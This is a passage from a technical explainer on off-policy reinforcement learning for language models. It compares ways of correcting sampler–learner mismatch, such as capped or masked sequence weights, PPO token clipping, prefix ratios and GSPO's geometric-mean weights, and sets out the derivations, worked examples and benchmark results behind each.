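This is the importance mass removed above c. The average weight is 1, so m_c is also the fraction of the total weight that the cap discards. In return, the variance no longer depends on length. Since min(w, c)² is never more than c·w,

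$$\mathbb{E}_q[\min(w,c)^2 f^2]\;\le\;c\,\mathbb{E}_p[f^2]$$

With a cap of 8 and 1,000 responses, the standard error for such an f is at most about 0.09, whether the responses have 100 tokens or 100,000.

The capped estimator is unbiased for a different set of probabilities, in which c·q(y|x) replaces the target's p(y|x) wherever p(y|x) is larger, so the total is less than one. In the earlier example of a response that the target gives 1% of the time and the sampler once in a million, a cap of 8 reduces the response's probability to 0.0008%. The bias is only about one percentage point, but if this is the only harmful response, the estimate misses nearly all of the harm.

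The mass removed by capping equals one minus the average capped weight. Capped weights have a small variance, so an ordinary batch gives a good estimate of this mass even when the measured ESS is badly wrong.

### Truncation and masking compared

Suppose a response has a weight of 50 and the cap is 8. The exact estimator multiplies its contribution by 50. Truncation multiplies it by 8, so the response keeps 16% of its proper influence, and masking multiplies it by zero. Both methods leave a weight of 7.9 unchanged, but masking reduces a weight of 8.1 to zero.

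Masking therefore gives zero weight to responses that have become much more likely under the target than under the sampler, which may include a rare success that training has reinforced. It removes importance mass P_p(w > c), which is c·P_q(w > c) more than truncation removes.

Many implementations also mask responses with very low weights. In verl's *Rollout Importance Sampling* (2025), a guide to the training library mentioned earlier, the lower limit defaults to one over the upper limit, or 1/8 here. A two-sided mask drops a response with a weight of 0.01, which truncation would keep, but that response had almost no influence anyway. The lower limit matters more when developers use the mask without weights, because every surviving response then counts equally, whether its weight was 0.2 or 7.

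Li recommends truncation when the mismatch is moderate and the data are clean, and masking when the mismatch is severe and the responses with the highest weights are likely to be garbage. The choice depends on why a weight is high. If the inference software assigned a token far too low a probability through a numerical error, a weight of 50 is meaningless, and truncating it to 8 still leaves it too high. If training has made the response more probable under the learner, the weight is correct and masking discards the data most useful for training. Splitting each token ratio into an engine factor and a staleness factor could help distinguish these cases.

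*Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang et al., 2026) tested both truncation and masking while training a small model on grade-school mathematics with samplers up to 12 updates behind. It tried limits of 2 and 8 on sequence weights, token ratios and the geometric mean of the token ratios. Truncating sequence weights at 8 delayed collapse the longest but did not prevent it. Masking sequences could exclude nearly every response at either limit. Most of these responses were probably excluded because their weights were too low. The average weight under the sampler is 1, so on average at most one response in eight can have a weight above 8, and an upper limit alone could hardly have excluded so many.

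### Masks based on divergence

Some masks use a measure of divergence instead of the size of the sequence weight. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes one that drops a response only if it meets two conditions. Its advantage A has to be negative, meaning that it scored worse than other responses to the same prompt, and its average log-probability has to have fallen by more than a threshold δ:

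$$A<0\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{q(y_t|x,y_{<t})}{p(y_t|x,y_{<t})}>\delta$$

The sum is minus the log of the sequence weight, so the second condition is the same as w < exp(−δT). The rule therefore drops responses with very low weights, while truncation limits very high ones. If δ were 0.01, for example, a response of 1,000 tokens would meet this condition only if its weight were below about 1/22,000. An exact sequence weight that small would already have made the response's contribution negligible. DeepSeek needs a separate mask because its training method, GRPO, weights token by token, and a response with a tiny sequence weight can consist almost entirely of tokens with ratios close to one.

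DeepSeek argues that a model learns most from its own mistakes, while failures it would no longer produce can mislead it or destabilise training. There is also a mathematical reason to treat failures differently, because training can lower their log-probability without limit, whereas training on a success has little effect once its log-probability is near zero. However, the mask keeps outdated successes and drops equally outdated failures, so the remaining data favour responses that the model has become less likely to produce. DeepSeek observed better stability in some training scenarios but gives no figures for the mask's effect. The public training library swift offers the same rule as an option, off by default.

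In *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) compute the KL divergence of the learner's next-token distribution from the sampler's at each position, over the entire vocabulary. They mask out the whole response if the divergence at any position exceeds a threshold δ. The remaining responses keep ordinary token ratios.

Token-weighted methods maximise an objective that only approximates the true reward. For rewards between 0 and 1, an older bound on the error is T(T − 1) times the largest KL divergence at any token. With 4,096 tokens and a largest divergence of 0.0001, this bound is 1,677, which is too large to be useful because the reward cannot exceed 1. Li and colleagues prove tighter bounds, which give 35.0 in the same case, or 8.2 if the divergence over the whole response is also at most 0.01.

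*Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* calls these bounds non-vacuous, but both are still well above 1. At this length, the first would fall below 1 only if no token had a divergence above about 0.000003. The paper's conference abstract makes the more modest claim that the method "reduces the vacuity of traditional bounds".

The guarantee also requires the divergence to stay below δ in every context the models could reach, including those in responses the mask drops. Li and colleagues object to masking single tokens because it leaves the two models as far apart as before, but masking whole responses does too. They suggest that the divergence condition is plausible when more than 70% of responses pass, but it is already false for the responses that fail.

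The threshold δ is the same for all lengths, so longer responses have more chances to exceed it. If each token independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of exceeding δ, the mask drops 1% of responses with 1,000 tokens and 26% of those with 30,000. Li and colleagues acknowledge this bias against long responses and propose a variant to reduce it.

### Adjusting the whole update

After capping the weights, developers can also adjust the update to how reliable the batch is. Huang and colleagues do this in a method called Variance Controlled Policy Optimization (VCPO), which adds two controls to sequence weights truncated at 8. The first changes the learning rate:

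$$\eta_{\text{eff}}=\eta\sqrt{\frac{\rho_{\text{off}}}{\rho_{\text{on}}}},\qquad \rho=\frac{\text{ESS}}{B}$$

B is the number of responses in the batch, ρ_off is the current ESS ratio, and ρ_on is a reference value measured at the start of an on-policy run. The square root comes from a rule of thumb for their optimiser that a batch k times larger allows a learning rate √k times higher. If the ratio falls from 1 to 0.09, the learning rate falls to 30% of its normal value.

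The reference value was 1.0 when responses had at most 2,048 tokens, but 0.55 in a tool-use task that allowed 12,288. A long task can therefore lose much of its sample size even without deliberate staleness.

Huang and colleagues compute the ESS from the uncapped weights, so the cap does not hide the degeneracy. The learning rate can therefore fall because of weights that no longer affect the gradient much. Suppose 63 responses have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 10,000. The cap reduces the large weight to 8, but the ESS is about 1 and the learning rate falls to an eighth. It cannot fall further in a batch of 64, because the ESS cannot drop below 1.

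The second control is the baseline b, the amount subtracted from each reward to reduce variance. With exact weights, a constant baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged. Let s_i be the gradient of the log-probability of response i. Minimising the average of w²(R − b)²‖s‖² over b gives

$$b^*=\frac{\sum_i w_i^2\,\|s_i\|^2\,R_i}{\sum_i w_i^2\,\|s_i\|^2}$$

For example, suppose two responses have gradients of equal size. The first has a weight of 8 and a reward of 1, and the second has a weight of 1 and a reward of 0. With the ordinary baseline, which is the average reward of 0.5, the first response's gradient is multiplied by 8 × (1 − 0.5) = 4. With the new baseline of 64/65, or about 0.985, the multiplier falls to about 0.12. It falls because the baseline is largely determined by the response that dominates the batch, so subtracting it removes most of that response's effect.

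This baseline introduces a slight bias in VCPO. Subtracting a constant adds no bias under exact weights, because the weighted average of s is then zero, but capping some of the weights generally makes that average nonzero. Computing b* from the same batch adds a further bias, which shrinks as the batch grows.

The baseline needs the size of each response's gradient, which would normally require a second pass through the model. Huang and colleagues avoid the second pass by accumulating two sums of gradients in one pass, which made each step 19% slower instead of twice as slow. In the tool-use task, VCPO with samplers up to two updates behind reached 27.8% on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition after 169 GPU hours, compared with 26.7% after 420 GPU hours for on-policy training.

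### Capping a group instead of a response

He, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training*, propose a cap on the average weight of a group of G responses to the same prompt. Their method, group mass capping (GMC-GRPO), rescales every weight in the group by the same factor:

$$\tilde w_i=w_i\,\min\left\{1,\frac{c}{\bar w}\right\},\qquad \bar w=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}w_i$$

Eight responses with weights of 50, 3, 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 have an average weight of 7. With c = 8, truncation reduces the first weight to 8 and masking sets it to zero, but group capping changes nothing because the average is below 8. With c = 2, group capping multiplies all eight weights by 2/7, which reduces the first to 14.3. This keeps every response and preserves the direction of the group's combined gradient.

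He and colleagues derive group capping by comparing all rules that never increase a weight and keep the group average at or below c. They prove that every such rule has the same upper bound on its mean squared gradient, and that its bias is at most a constant times the importance mass it removes. Group capping removes the excess of the group average over c, which is the least any of these rules can remove.

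As groups grow, the average weight approaches 1, so the cap applies less often and its bias disappears. Capping each response separately leaves a bias however large the group is. He and colleagues prove that the effect of delay declines faster with group size, but only when the weights stay within a fixed distance of 1, and long responses easily violate this condition.

The two methods also differ in variance, even though they share a bound. Group capping multiplies every weight in the group by the same number, which does not change the ESS, so the group above still has an ESS of 1.25. Truncation at 8 raises it to 2.6. Group capping limits how far a dominant response can move the model, but that response still determines the direction of the group's update.

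He and colleagues simulated a system in which longer responses arrived later, with an average delay of about 140 to 160 updates. They compared group capping with TIC-GRPO, VCPO and unmodified GRPO. TIC-GRPO masks responses whose weights are above a limit. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, with several answers sampled per problem.

| Method | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
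|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 21.6% | 28.0% | 36.1% |
| VCPO (truncation) | 38.8% | 33.6% | 43.6% |
| TIC-GRPO (masking) | 37.8% | 51.8% | 58.0% |
| GMC-GRPO (group capping) | 41.5% | 56.2% | 59.6% |

Masking did much better than VCPO on the two larger models, whereas truncation lasted longer than masking in Huang and colleagues' tests. VCPO also changes the learning rate and the baseline, so the table does not isolate the effect of truncation. When the models gave only their most probable answer, group capping scored 60.6% on the 4B model, slightly below the 61.5% for masking.

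### How much correction is left for long responses

An obvious objection is that a cap which affects most long responses leaves little of the correction that justified sequence weights. For log-normal weights with the token differences of the running example, a cap of 8 has the following effects:

| Response length (tokens) | Sampler's responses above the cap | Mass removed by truncation | Mass removed by masking | ESS after truncation, as a share of N |
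|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.15% | 67% |
| 10,000 | 2.1% | 32% | 48% | 17% |
| 30,000 | 1.0% | 79% | 87% | 4.4% |

The cap never affects most of the sampler's responses, and at 30,000 tokens it affects only 1% of them. But that 1% represents 87% of what the target would write, so truncation discards 79% of the total weight. The ESS rises from 0.0006% to 4.4% of the sample, but only because truncation replaces the target with a distribution much closer to the sampler.

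Some common checks would miss this. The verl guide recommends capping sequence weights at between 2 and 10, and considers it ideal if fewer than 10% of weights exceed the cap. That share is below 10% in every row of the table, and it falls between 10,000 and 30,000 tokens even as the correction gets worse. The average capped weight is much more informative, since it falls from 0.68 to 0.21.

Raising the cap is impractical at this length, because limiting the loss to 10% would require a cap of about 15,000 and the bound on the variance rises in proportion to the cap. Group capping helps somewhat, but with groups of 16 and a limit of 8 on the average, it would still remove at least 52% of the mass at 30,000 tokens.

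The objection is much weaker when the two models are close. The guide also warns developers when the ESS falls below 30% of the batch. If the true ESS is 30% and the weights are log-normal, truncating them at 8 removes only about 3% of the mass. At an ESS of 55%, the reference value in Huang and colleagues' tool-use task, it removes about 0.2%. Capped sequence weights therefore correct modest mismatch well, even over many thousands of tokens.

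Supporters can also reply that training does not need an accurate average. By the inequality above, even an update that is far too small can make progress if its expected direction agrees with the true gradient. But nothing guarantees that agreement once most of the mass is gone. The remaining mass comes mainly from responses that both models would give, so the learner gets little information about behaviour it has recently acquired.

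Yingru Li helped develop the case for sequence weights. But in the later paper *Beyond Precision*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) write that importance sampling might fail during extended training runs, and they propose scheduling the learning rate instead.

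## The case for weighting each token and keeping the two models close

Most training systems avoid the sequence weight. They multiply each token's gradient by that token's ratio alone and limit how far the learner can move from the sampler on one batch of data. The resulting gradient is biased, but it contains no long product, so its variance does not grow exponentially with length. Supporters argue that the bias is small while the two models are close, and that keeping them close is easier than controlling the product.

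### PPO clipping

The idea predates its use on language models. Schulman and colleagues introduced trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) in 2015 and proximal policy optimisation (PPO) in 2017, for agents that take many actions in a row. When the agent is a language model, each token is an action, and the state is the prefix (the prompt and all the tokens so far).

*Sequence-level vs. Token-level Importance Sampling in RL for LLMs*, a blog post whose author first favoured sequence weights and later token weights, lists three sources of error in training on stale data. The sampler, rather than the model being trained, chose each token, wrote the prefix before it, and wrote the ending that earned the reward. TRPO and PPO use the token ratio to correct only the choice of token, and rely on the two models staying close to keep the errors from prefixes and endings small.

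PPO keeps the models close by clipping. For a token with ratio r_t and advantage A_t, it maximises

$$\min\big(r_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(r_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)$$

where the clip function replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest limit, and ε is usually about 0.2. When the minimum selects a clipped ratio, small changes to the model no longer affect the value, so the token contributes no gradient. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same rule as a mask, which keeps a token only if

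$$A_t(r_t-1)\le 0\quad\text{or}\quad |r_t-1|\le\epsilon$$

Suppose the sampler gave a token a probability of 0.5. If the token's advantage is positive, updates make it more likely, and PPO drops it from the update once its probability passes 0.6. If the advantage is negative, PPO drops it once its probability falls below 0.4. PPO always keeps a token whose probability has moved in the wrong direction. For example, if the token has a positive advantage but its probability has fallen to 0.3, the update would raise that probability and bring the learner back towards the sampler.

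Unlike truncation, clipping therefore leaves a token with a negative advantage and a ratio of 50 at its full weight of 50. Li and colleagues, who proposed masking whole responses by their largest divergence, explain that this is correct when the learner has become much more likely to choose a bad token. But if the ratio comes from a numerical error, the gradient is huge and meaningless. Clipping also does not keep ratios inside the range. A dropped token no longer contributes to the update, but updates on other tokens change the same parameters and can still move its probability further.

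Current systems keep the token ratios and the one-sided mask, but many have dropped PPO's value model. This second network predicts the reward from each prefix, which gives each token its own advantage. GRPO instead compares whole responses to the same prompt, so all the tokens in a response share one advantage.

### The first-order approximation

Zheng and colleagues, of Alibaba's Qwen team, give a short derivation of token weights for language models. They write each token ratio as 1 + d_t, where d_t is small, and expand the product:

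$$w=\prod_{t=1}^{T}(1+d_t)=1+\sum_t d_t+\sum_{s<t}d_s d_t+\dots\;\approx\;1+\sum_t d_t$$

The approximation drops every term that multiplies two or more of the d's. The gradient of d_t is r_t times the gradient of the token's log-probability, because the sampler's probability in the denominator does not depend on the learner's parameters. Therefore

$$\nabla_\theta J\;\approx\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\Big[R(x,y)\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y_t|x,y_{<t})\Big]$$

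The exact gradient has the same form, with the sequence weight w in place of r_t. When the two models are identical, both weights are 1 and the two gradients are equal.

The approximation can fail even when no single ratio is large. If ten tokens each have a ratio of 1.2, which is within PPO's usual clipping range, the true weight is 1.2¹⁰ = 6.19, while the first-order value is 1 + 10 × 0.2 = 3. The gap in the gradient is wider, because the exact formula multiplies each token's gradient by 6.19 and the token-level formula multiplies it by 1.2.

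In real responses the d's have both signs and partly cancel. In the running example, where the log-ratios have a standard deviation of 0.02, the sum of the d's has a standard deviation of 0.02√T. The sum of the dropped pairs has a standard deviation of about 0.0004T/√2, which grows faster with length. The two standard deviations are equal at about 5,000 tokens, and at 30,000 tokens the second is more than twice the first. At that length the first-order value would be negative for about 39% of responses, although a real weight can't be negative. The approximation therefore works only if the two models are close over the whole response, which is a much stricter condition than being close at each token.

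### The uncorrected prefixes

Li and Liu report that, for a response of T tokens, the bias of the token-weighted gradient is of order T²Δ_max. Δ_max is the largest total variation distance between the two models' next-token distributions, and total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. Doubling the response length therefore quadruples the bound.

The T² factor comes from adding up per-token errors that grow along the response. By token t, differences between the two models have accumulated over t − 1 tokens, so their distributions over prefixes can differ by up to (t − 1)Δ_max. The gradient for token t is averaged over the sampler's prefixes, so it can be wrong by an amount proportional to this difference. Adding these errors over all T tokens gives a total proportional to T(T − 1)/2 times Δ_max. The text sampled after each token causes an error of the same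 order. With a Δ_max of 0.001, the bound on the difference between prefix distributions reaches 1, the largest difference possible, after 1,000 tokens.

In the earlier example, the sampler takes a line of reasoning 1% of the time and the target takes it 10% of the time. Token weighting gives a weight of 10 to the token that starts this line. If the models agree afterwards, it gives every later token a weight of 1, although the exact weight for those tokens is still 10. The learner therefore trains on the rest of the argument as though it reached that point only 1% of the time.

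Keeping the models close helps more than this bound suggests. The older bound that Li and colleagues set out to tighten limits the error in the objective, not its gradient. In terms of total variation it is 2T(T − 1)Δ_max², so halving the distance between the models divides it by four. It comes from multiplying the shift in prefixes by the average advantage that the target gains by choosing tokens differently, and both vanish when the models agree.

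Li and Liu consider the bias tolerable when the two models differ only because of parameter updates, since clipping can limit those updates. They think it becomes intolerable when engine mismatch or expert switching adds differences that the training algorithm does not control.

### The Qwen experiments

Zheng and colleagues tested token weighting on a version of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters. The training set had 4,096 mathematics problems with checkable answers, and responses could be up to 32,768 tokens long. They deliberately made the engine mismatch large by generating text in 8-bit arithmetic and training in 16-bit. Each update used 1,024 responses, 16 for each of 64 problems, and took five to six GPU hours. The whole study took hundreds of thousands of GPU hours.

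The MiniRL algorithm uses two ratios for each token. The first is the weight, which is the token's probability under the learner divided by its probability in the inference software that generated the text, capped at 5. The second is used to decide on clipping, and is the learner's probability divided by the probability under its own older parameters, with both computed by the training software.

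This choice of reference matters when the inference and training software give different probabilities for the same token. Suppose the inference software gave a token a probability of 0.1 and the training software gives it 0.3 with the same parameters. If the clipping ratio had the inference software's probability in its denominator, it would be 3 before any update, and PPO would drop the token if its advantage were positive. With the training software as the reference, the clipping ratio is 1, and PPO keeps the token with a weight of 3.

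The team compared one update per batch with two, four and eight, enlarging the batch each time so that every update still used 1,024 responses. Some runs also used routing replay, which makes the training software reuse earlier choices of experts from either the training or the inference software.

| Updates per batch | Best combination | Combinations that collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (on-policy) | Token weights without replay | No correction for engine mismatch |
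| 2 | Clipping, with replay of the training software's choices | No clipping; no replay |
| 4 | Clipping, with replay of the inference software's choices | No clipping; no replay; replay of the training software's choices |
| 8 | Clipping, with replay of the inference software's choices | Replay of the training software's choices |

In the on-policy runs, removing the engine correction made training collapse quickly and entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads probability over possible next tokens, fall sharply. Replay reduced the mismatch between the engines but did not improve performance, and it could not stabilize runs without the correction. Once training was stable, the on-policy and off-policy runs reached similar peak scores.

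Zheng and colleagues conclude that training is stable and performs well when the first-order approximation holds. Training collapsed without engine correction, which fits this account. Dividing each response's gradient by its length, as GRPO does, also breaks the approximation, but training remained stable and only the scores suffered, which fits less well. The team did not test capped sequence weights, so the experiments cannot show whether they work better than weighting each token. With responses this long, the approximation would fail badly in the running example, where the models differ by 2% per token. Either the models in the experiments stayed much closer than that, or training can succeed with a gradient that is far from exact.

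### Which tokens to drop

PPO uses the probability ratio of one sampled token to measure how far the learner has moved, which can be misleading. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) compares a token whose probability rises from 0.00001 to 0.001 with one whose probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80. The rare token has a ratio of 100, far outside the range PPO usually permits, although less than 0.1% of the total probability has moved. The common token has a ratio of 0.81, which is within that range, although 19% of the total probability has moved.

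*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces the ratio test with a test of the divergence between the two next-token distributions. Its method, DPPO, drops a token only if the divergence is above a threshold and the update would increase the divergence further.

Tests by other groups disagree about how much this helps. Two papers each tested Qwen3-8B-Base on four mathematics benchmarks, two of which they shared. *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (Cai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports average scores of 39.0% for DPPO and 27.7% for GRPO. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 49.5% and 49.1%. The two GRPO baselines on AIME 2024 are 34.6% and 23.4%, so differences in training and evaluation settings can matter about as much as the choice of mask.

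In *Prosperity Before Collapse*, Zheng, Zhao and Chen (2026) found that clipping removes useful tokens when the data are old. They trained models on responses that were at least 256 updates out of date. Across 90 million training tokens, those with ratios further from 1 tended to come from positions where the model was less certain. The tokens that PPO dropped most often included "First", "Thus" and "verify", which often begin a new step of reasoning. Without clipping, training at first went much better, sometimes matching training on fresh data, but then collapsed.

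M2PO checks only the tokens that PPO could clip, which have a positive advantage and a ratio above 1, or a negative advantage and a ratio below 1. It computes the mean of (log r_t)² over these tokens in the batch. If the mean is above 0.04, M2PO drops the token with the largest value and recomputes the mean, repeating until the mean is 0.04 or less.

Suppose a batch has 1,000 such tokens, 990 with a log-ratio of 0.1 and ten with a ratio of 10. The mean squared log-ratio is 0.063. M2PO would drop five of the ten outliers, which brings the mean within its limit at 0.037, and keep the other five at full weight. PPO would drop all ten. If the batch had only one outlier, M2PO would keep it, so whether M2PO keeps a token depends on the rest of the batch.

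On Qwen2.5-32B, M2PO reduced the share of dropped tokens from 1.22% to 0.06%. It averaged 52.6% over eight mathematics benchmarks with stale data, while GRPO averaged 47.0% with equally stale data and 51.6% with fresh data. On Qwen3-Base-4B, the corresponding scores were 51.3%, 40.1% and 50.7%. These scores come from the checkpoint with the best average on the same benchmarks, which inflates every method's score and can hide a later decline. The training curves are better evidence of stability, and they show no collapse for M2PO.

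M2PO does not make the sequence weights usable. Its threshold of 0.04 is a hundred times the mean square in the running example. At that level, if tokens were independent, the log-weight of a 1,000-token response would have a variance of 40. If the method works, it is because the learner can improve without the full correction.

The sign of the advantage also affects which tokens do harm. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *BAPO* that responses with negative advantages dominate the off-policy gradient, and they adjust the clipping limits during training to restore the balance. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) reports that widening the clipping range from [0.8, 1.2] to [0, 5] restored strong early learning from stale data, but training later collapsed. The paper traces the collapse to tokens with low ratios and negative advantages, and finds that the damaging updates come from the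 text after those tokens.

### Prefix ratios

That last finding makes sense if uncorrected prefixes are the problem. Suppose the sampler takes a certain wrong step with probability 0.5 and the learner now takes it with probability 0.005, a ratio of 0.01. The tokens after that step can all have ratios near 1, because both models would continue from it in much the same way. Token weighting then gives those later tokens nearly full weight, although the learner would now produce them only about a hundredth as often as the sampler.

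Lei, Cheng and Tao (2026), in *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio*, and Cai and colleagues both derive a weight that corrects the prefix:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\Big[\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{t} r_i\Big)A^{p}_t\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y_t|x,y_{<t})\Big]$$

The weight for token t is the product of the ratios up to and including that token, much like the per-decision weights used in off-policy evaluation. The formula is exact only if the advantage A^p_t is defined with the target generating the rest of the response. GRPO takes its rewards from responses whose endings the sampler generated. Correcting for those endings requires multiplying by the remaining ratios, which brings back the full sequence weight.

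The prefix product also brings back the exponential growth in variance. In the running example, the variance is 0.5 at token 1,000 and 54 at token 10,000, so the weights are usable only for early tokens. When Cai and colleagues trained with the raw product, training was highly unstable and eventually collapsed even when they removed extreme ratios.

Lei and colleagues' method, MinPRO, replaces the product of the earlier tokens' ratios with the smallest of those ratios, and multiplies each token's own ratio by it. In the example of the abandoned step, later tokens get a weight of about 0.01, which is correct. But the smallest earlier ratio is almost always below 1, so MinPRO can rarely give extra weight to tokens that follow a prefix the learner has made more likely. In the example of the line of reasoning that rises from 1% to 10%, later tokens should have a weight of 10 but get at most about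 1.

In Lei and colleagues' tests with delayed data, MinPRO had the highest peak performance of the methods compared. GRPO oscillated and earned much lower rewards than without the delay. CISPO, which caps token ratios but drops no tokens, collapsed. They attribute these failures to missing prefix weights, but CISPO also collapsed without the delay, so it must have had some other problem too.

Cai and colleagues instead take the geometric mean of the ratios up to token t, which is the prefix product raised to the power 1/t. This makes the variance fall as the prefix grows, but it also removes most of the correction. If a prefix of 1,000 tokens has a true weight of 0.01, its geometric mean is 0.995. Their method, TAPO, also narrows the clipping range along the response, from 0.2 either side of 1 at the first token to 0.0003 below and 0.0004 above at the last. Even that final range allows the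 prefix product to vary from about 1/400 to 3,000 in a response of 20,000 tokens.

TAPO averaged 41.0% on the four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 27.7% for GRPO. RIPO, an earlier method from some of the same researchers, scored 40.5% with ordinary token ratios, so most of the improvement over GRPO is possible without any weight on the prefix. On a 1.7-billion-parameter model, TAPO scored 14.6% and RIPO 14.3%.

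### Turns and selected tokens

An agent's run divides naturally into turns, which are units between a token and a whole response, because the agent stops after each turn to wait for a tool or a website. Multiplying the token weights within a turn would correct for everything the agent wrote in that turn, but not for earlier turns. The variance of this product would depend on the length of the turn.

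Li, Elmahdy and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Training for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, weight each turn by the geometric mean of its token ratios. If 19 tokens in a turn have a ratio of 1 and one formatting token has a ratio of 8, the turn gets a weight of 1.11. They chose to weight by turn after studying a failed run in which a 7-billion-parameter model learned to use a search engine. The ratios of formatting tokens became erratic shortly before step 250. The model then stopped producing valid tool calls, and the gradients exploded.

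Turn-level weights reduced the size of the gradients by several orders of magnitude, but occasional spikes remained and performance still sometimes dropped sharply. The researchers therefore also divided the whole update by the size of the gradient that clipping removed, whenever that size was above 1. This makes the step smaller when a batch has many badly outdated tokens.

On five medical benchmarks, PPO with both controls averaged 53.9%. GRPO with only the second control averaged 55.3%, and Search-R1, an existing method for training search agents, reached 46.1% at its best checkpoint. The highest score came from a method without turn weights, so the experiment gives little reason to think the turn is the right unit for weighting.

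Li, Li and colleagues change the weights of selected tokens with a method adapted from rejection sampling, which turns samples from one distribution into samples from another by discarding some of them. At each position, they find the largest ratio, M_t, among the sampler's most likely tokens. They accept the sampled token, whose ratio is r_t, with probability r_t/M_t. An accepted token gets a weight of 1, while a rejected token stays in the data with r_t as its weight.

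They prove that accepted tokens follow the target's distribution, and conclude that removing their weights adds no bias. This would be true if they discarded the rejected tokens. Those tokens no longer follow the sampler's distribution, so their ordinary ratios are wrong. For any function f of the token, if M is the largest ratio over the whole vocabulary, the average over accepted and rejected tokens together is

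$$\mathbb{E}_{p}\left[f\left(1+\frac{1-r}{M}\right)\right]$$

which generally differs from the target's average of f. In the earlier example with a refusal and a harmful answer, treat each answer as one token. The harmful answer has a ratio of 4, which is also the largest ratio, so the test always accepts it and gives it a weight of 1. The estimated rate of harm is then 10%, the sampler's rate, when the true rate is 40%.

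The method may still help training by shrinking the largest weights, much as a cap does. It improved all twelve reported averages by between 0.6 and 6.4 percentage points, across three training algorithms, three models and two kinds of task. One of the smaller gains, for GSPO on mathematics, depends on how many of the sampler's likely tokens the test includes. With ten, which the paper describes as its standard setting, the score was 52.3%, compared with 52.4% without the method. On the same benchmarks, CISPO, which simply caps token ratios, scored 54.4%, while GRPO with selective weights scored 52.6%.

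Li, Li and colleagues also varied the number of updates per batch from 4 to 16. Selective weights helped at every setting, but with or without them, accuracy fell as the number of updates rose.

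## The case for shrinking or normalising sequence weights

When a reward scores a whole response, there is reason to give the response a single weight. But exact sequence weights leave most long responses with almost no influence, and truncation changes only the largest weights. Some researchers therefore compress the whole range of weights so that more of the batch contributes to the update. They take a root of each weight, divide the weights by their total, or pass them through a smooth function.

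### GSPO and the geometric mean

Alibaba's Qwen team trained its Qwen3 models with Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), and *ACLArena* (2026) still uses it to train agents. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, replace the sequence weight w with its T-th root, where T is the number of tokens:

$$s=w^{1/T}=\exp\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log r_t\right)$$

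This is the geometric mean of the token ratios. For the earlier three-token response with ratios of 1.25, 1 and 2, the sequence weight is 2.5 and s is about 1.36. GSPO then applies PPO's clipping rule to s, with a range from 0.9997 to 1.0004, so it keeps or drops whole responses. It gives all the tokens in a response it keeps the same weight.

The GSPO paper argues that GRPO's token ratios misapply importance sampling, which relies on averaging over many samples from a distribution. GRPO samples only one token from each next-token distribution, so Zheng and colleagues conclude that the ratio adds noise without correcting anything, and that the noise builds up over long responses. They propose that the unit of optimisation should match the unit of reward.

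The objection that each prefix is sampled only once is weak, because errors partly cancel over the many tokens in a batch and a weight can still be right on average. Exact sequence weights rely on the same averaging, since a long response almost never occurs twice. A more serious problem is that token ratios do not correct for the prefix, and neither does a geometric mean very close to 1.

The experiments are more persuasive. Zheng and colleagues trained a model based on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, with four updates per batch. GSPO reached higher training rewards and benchmark scores than GRPO with the same compute. Each update changed about 10% of the experts activated for a given response, which made token ratios fluctuate. GRPO needed routing replay to converge, while GSPO trained stably without it.

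### A filter in place of a correction

In the running example, the log token ratios have a standard deviation of 0.02. At 10,000 tokens, their average over a response has a standard deviation of 0.02/√10,000 = 0.0002, so s typically differs from 1 by a few ten-thousandths. The sequence weight ranges from about 0.02 to 1 within one standard deviation of its median. Multiplying a gradient by 1.0002 or 0.9998 has no practical effect, so s can affect training only if it is used to choose which responses to drop.

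In *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on mathematics with GSPO, then removed the sequence weight s from the gradient while still using it to drop responses. The learning curves with and without s in the gradient mostly overlapped, which was predictable because the clipping range capped a successful response's weight at 1.0008. GSPO's benefits must come from dropping responses, or from other choices such as dividing each response's gradient by its length.

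GSPO's filter resembles the mask in DeepSeek-V3.2, which drops failed responses whose average log-probability has fallen by more than a threshold. GSPO's lower limit is the same rule with a threshold of 0.0003 per token, and its upper limit adds a similar rule for successful ones. GSPO dropped about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO and still learned faster. Zheng and colleagues take this as evidence that GRPO's gradients are noisy, but it could also mean that discarding outdated responses is useful in itself.

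The two limits affect successes and failures differently. Because responses come from the sampler, their average log-ratio per token is minus the KL divergence per token, so it is negative whenever the models differ. At 10,000 tokens in the running example, about 31% of responses fall below the lower limit and only 0.1% above the upper one. Doubling the standard deviation to 0.04 would put 89% below the lower limit, and GSPO would then discard most failures. These figures leave out the effect of training, which tends to make failures less likely and successes more likely.

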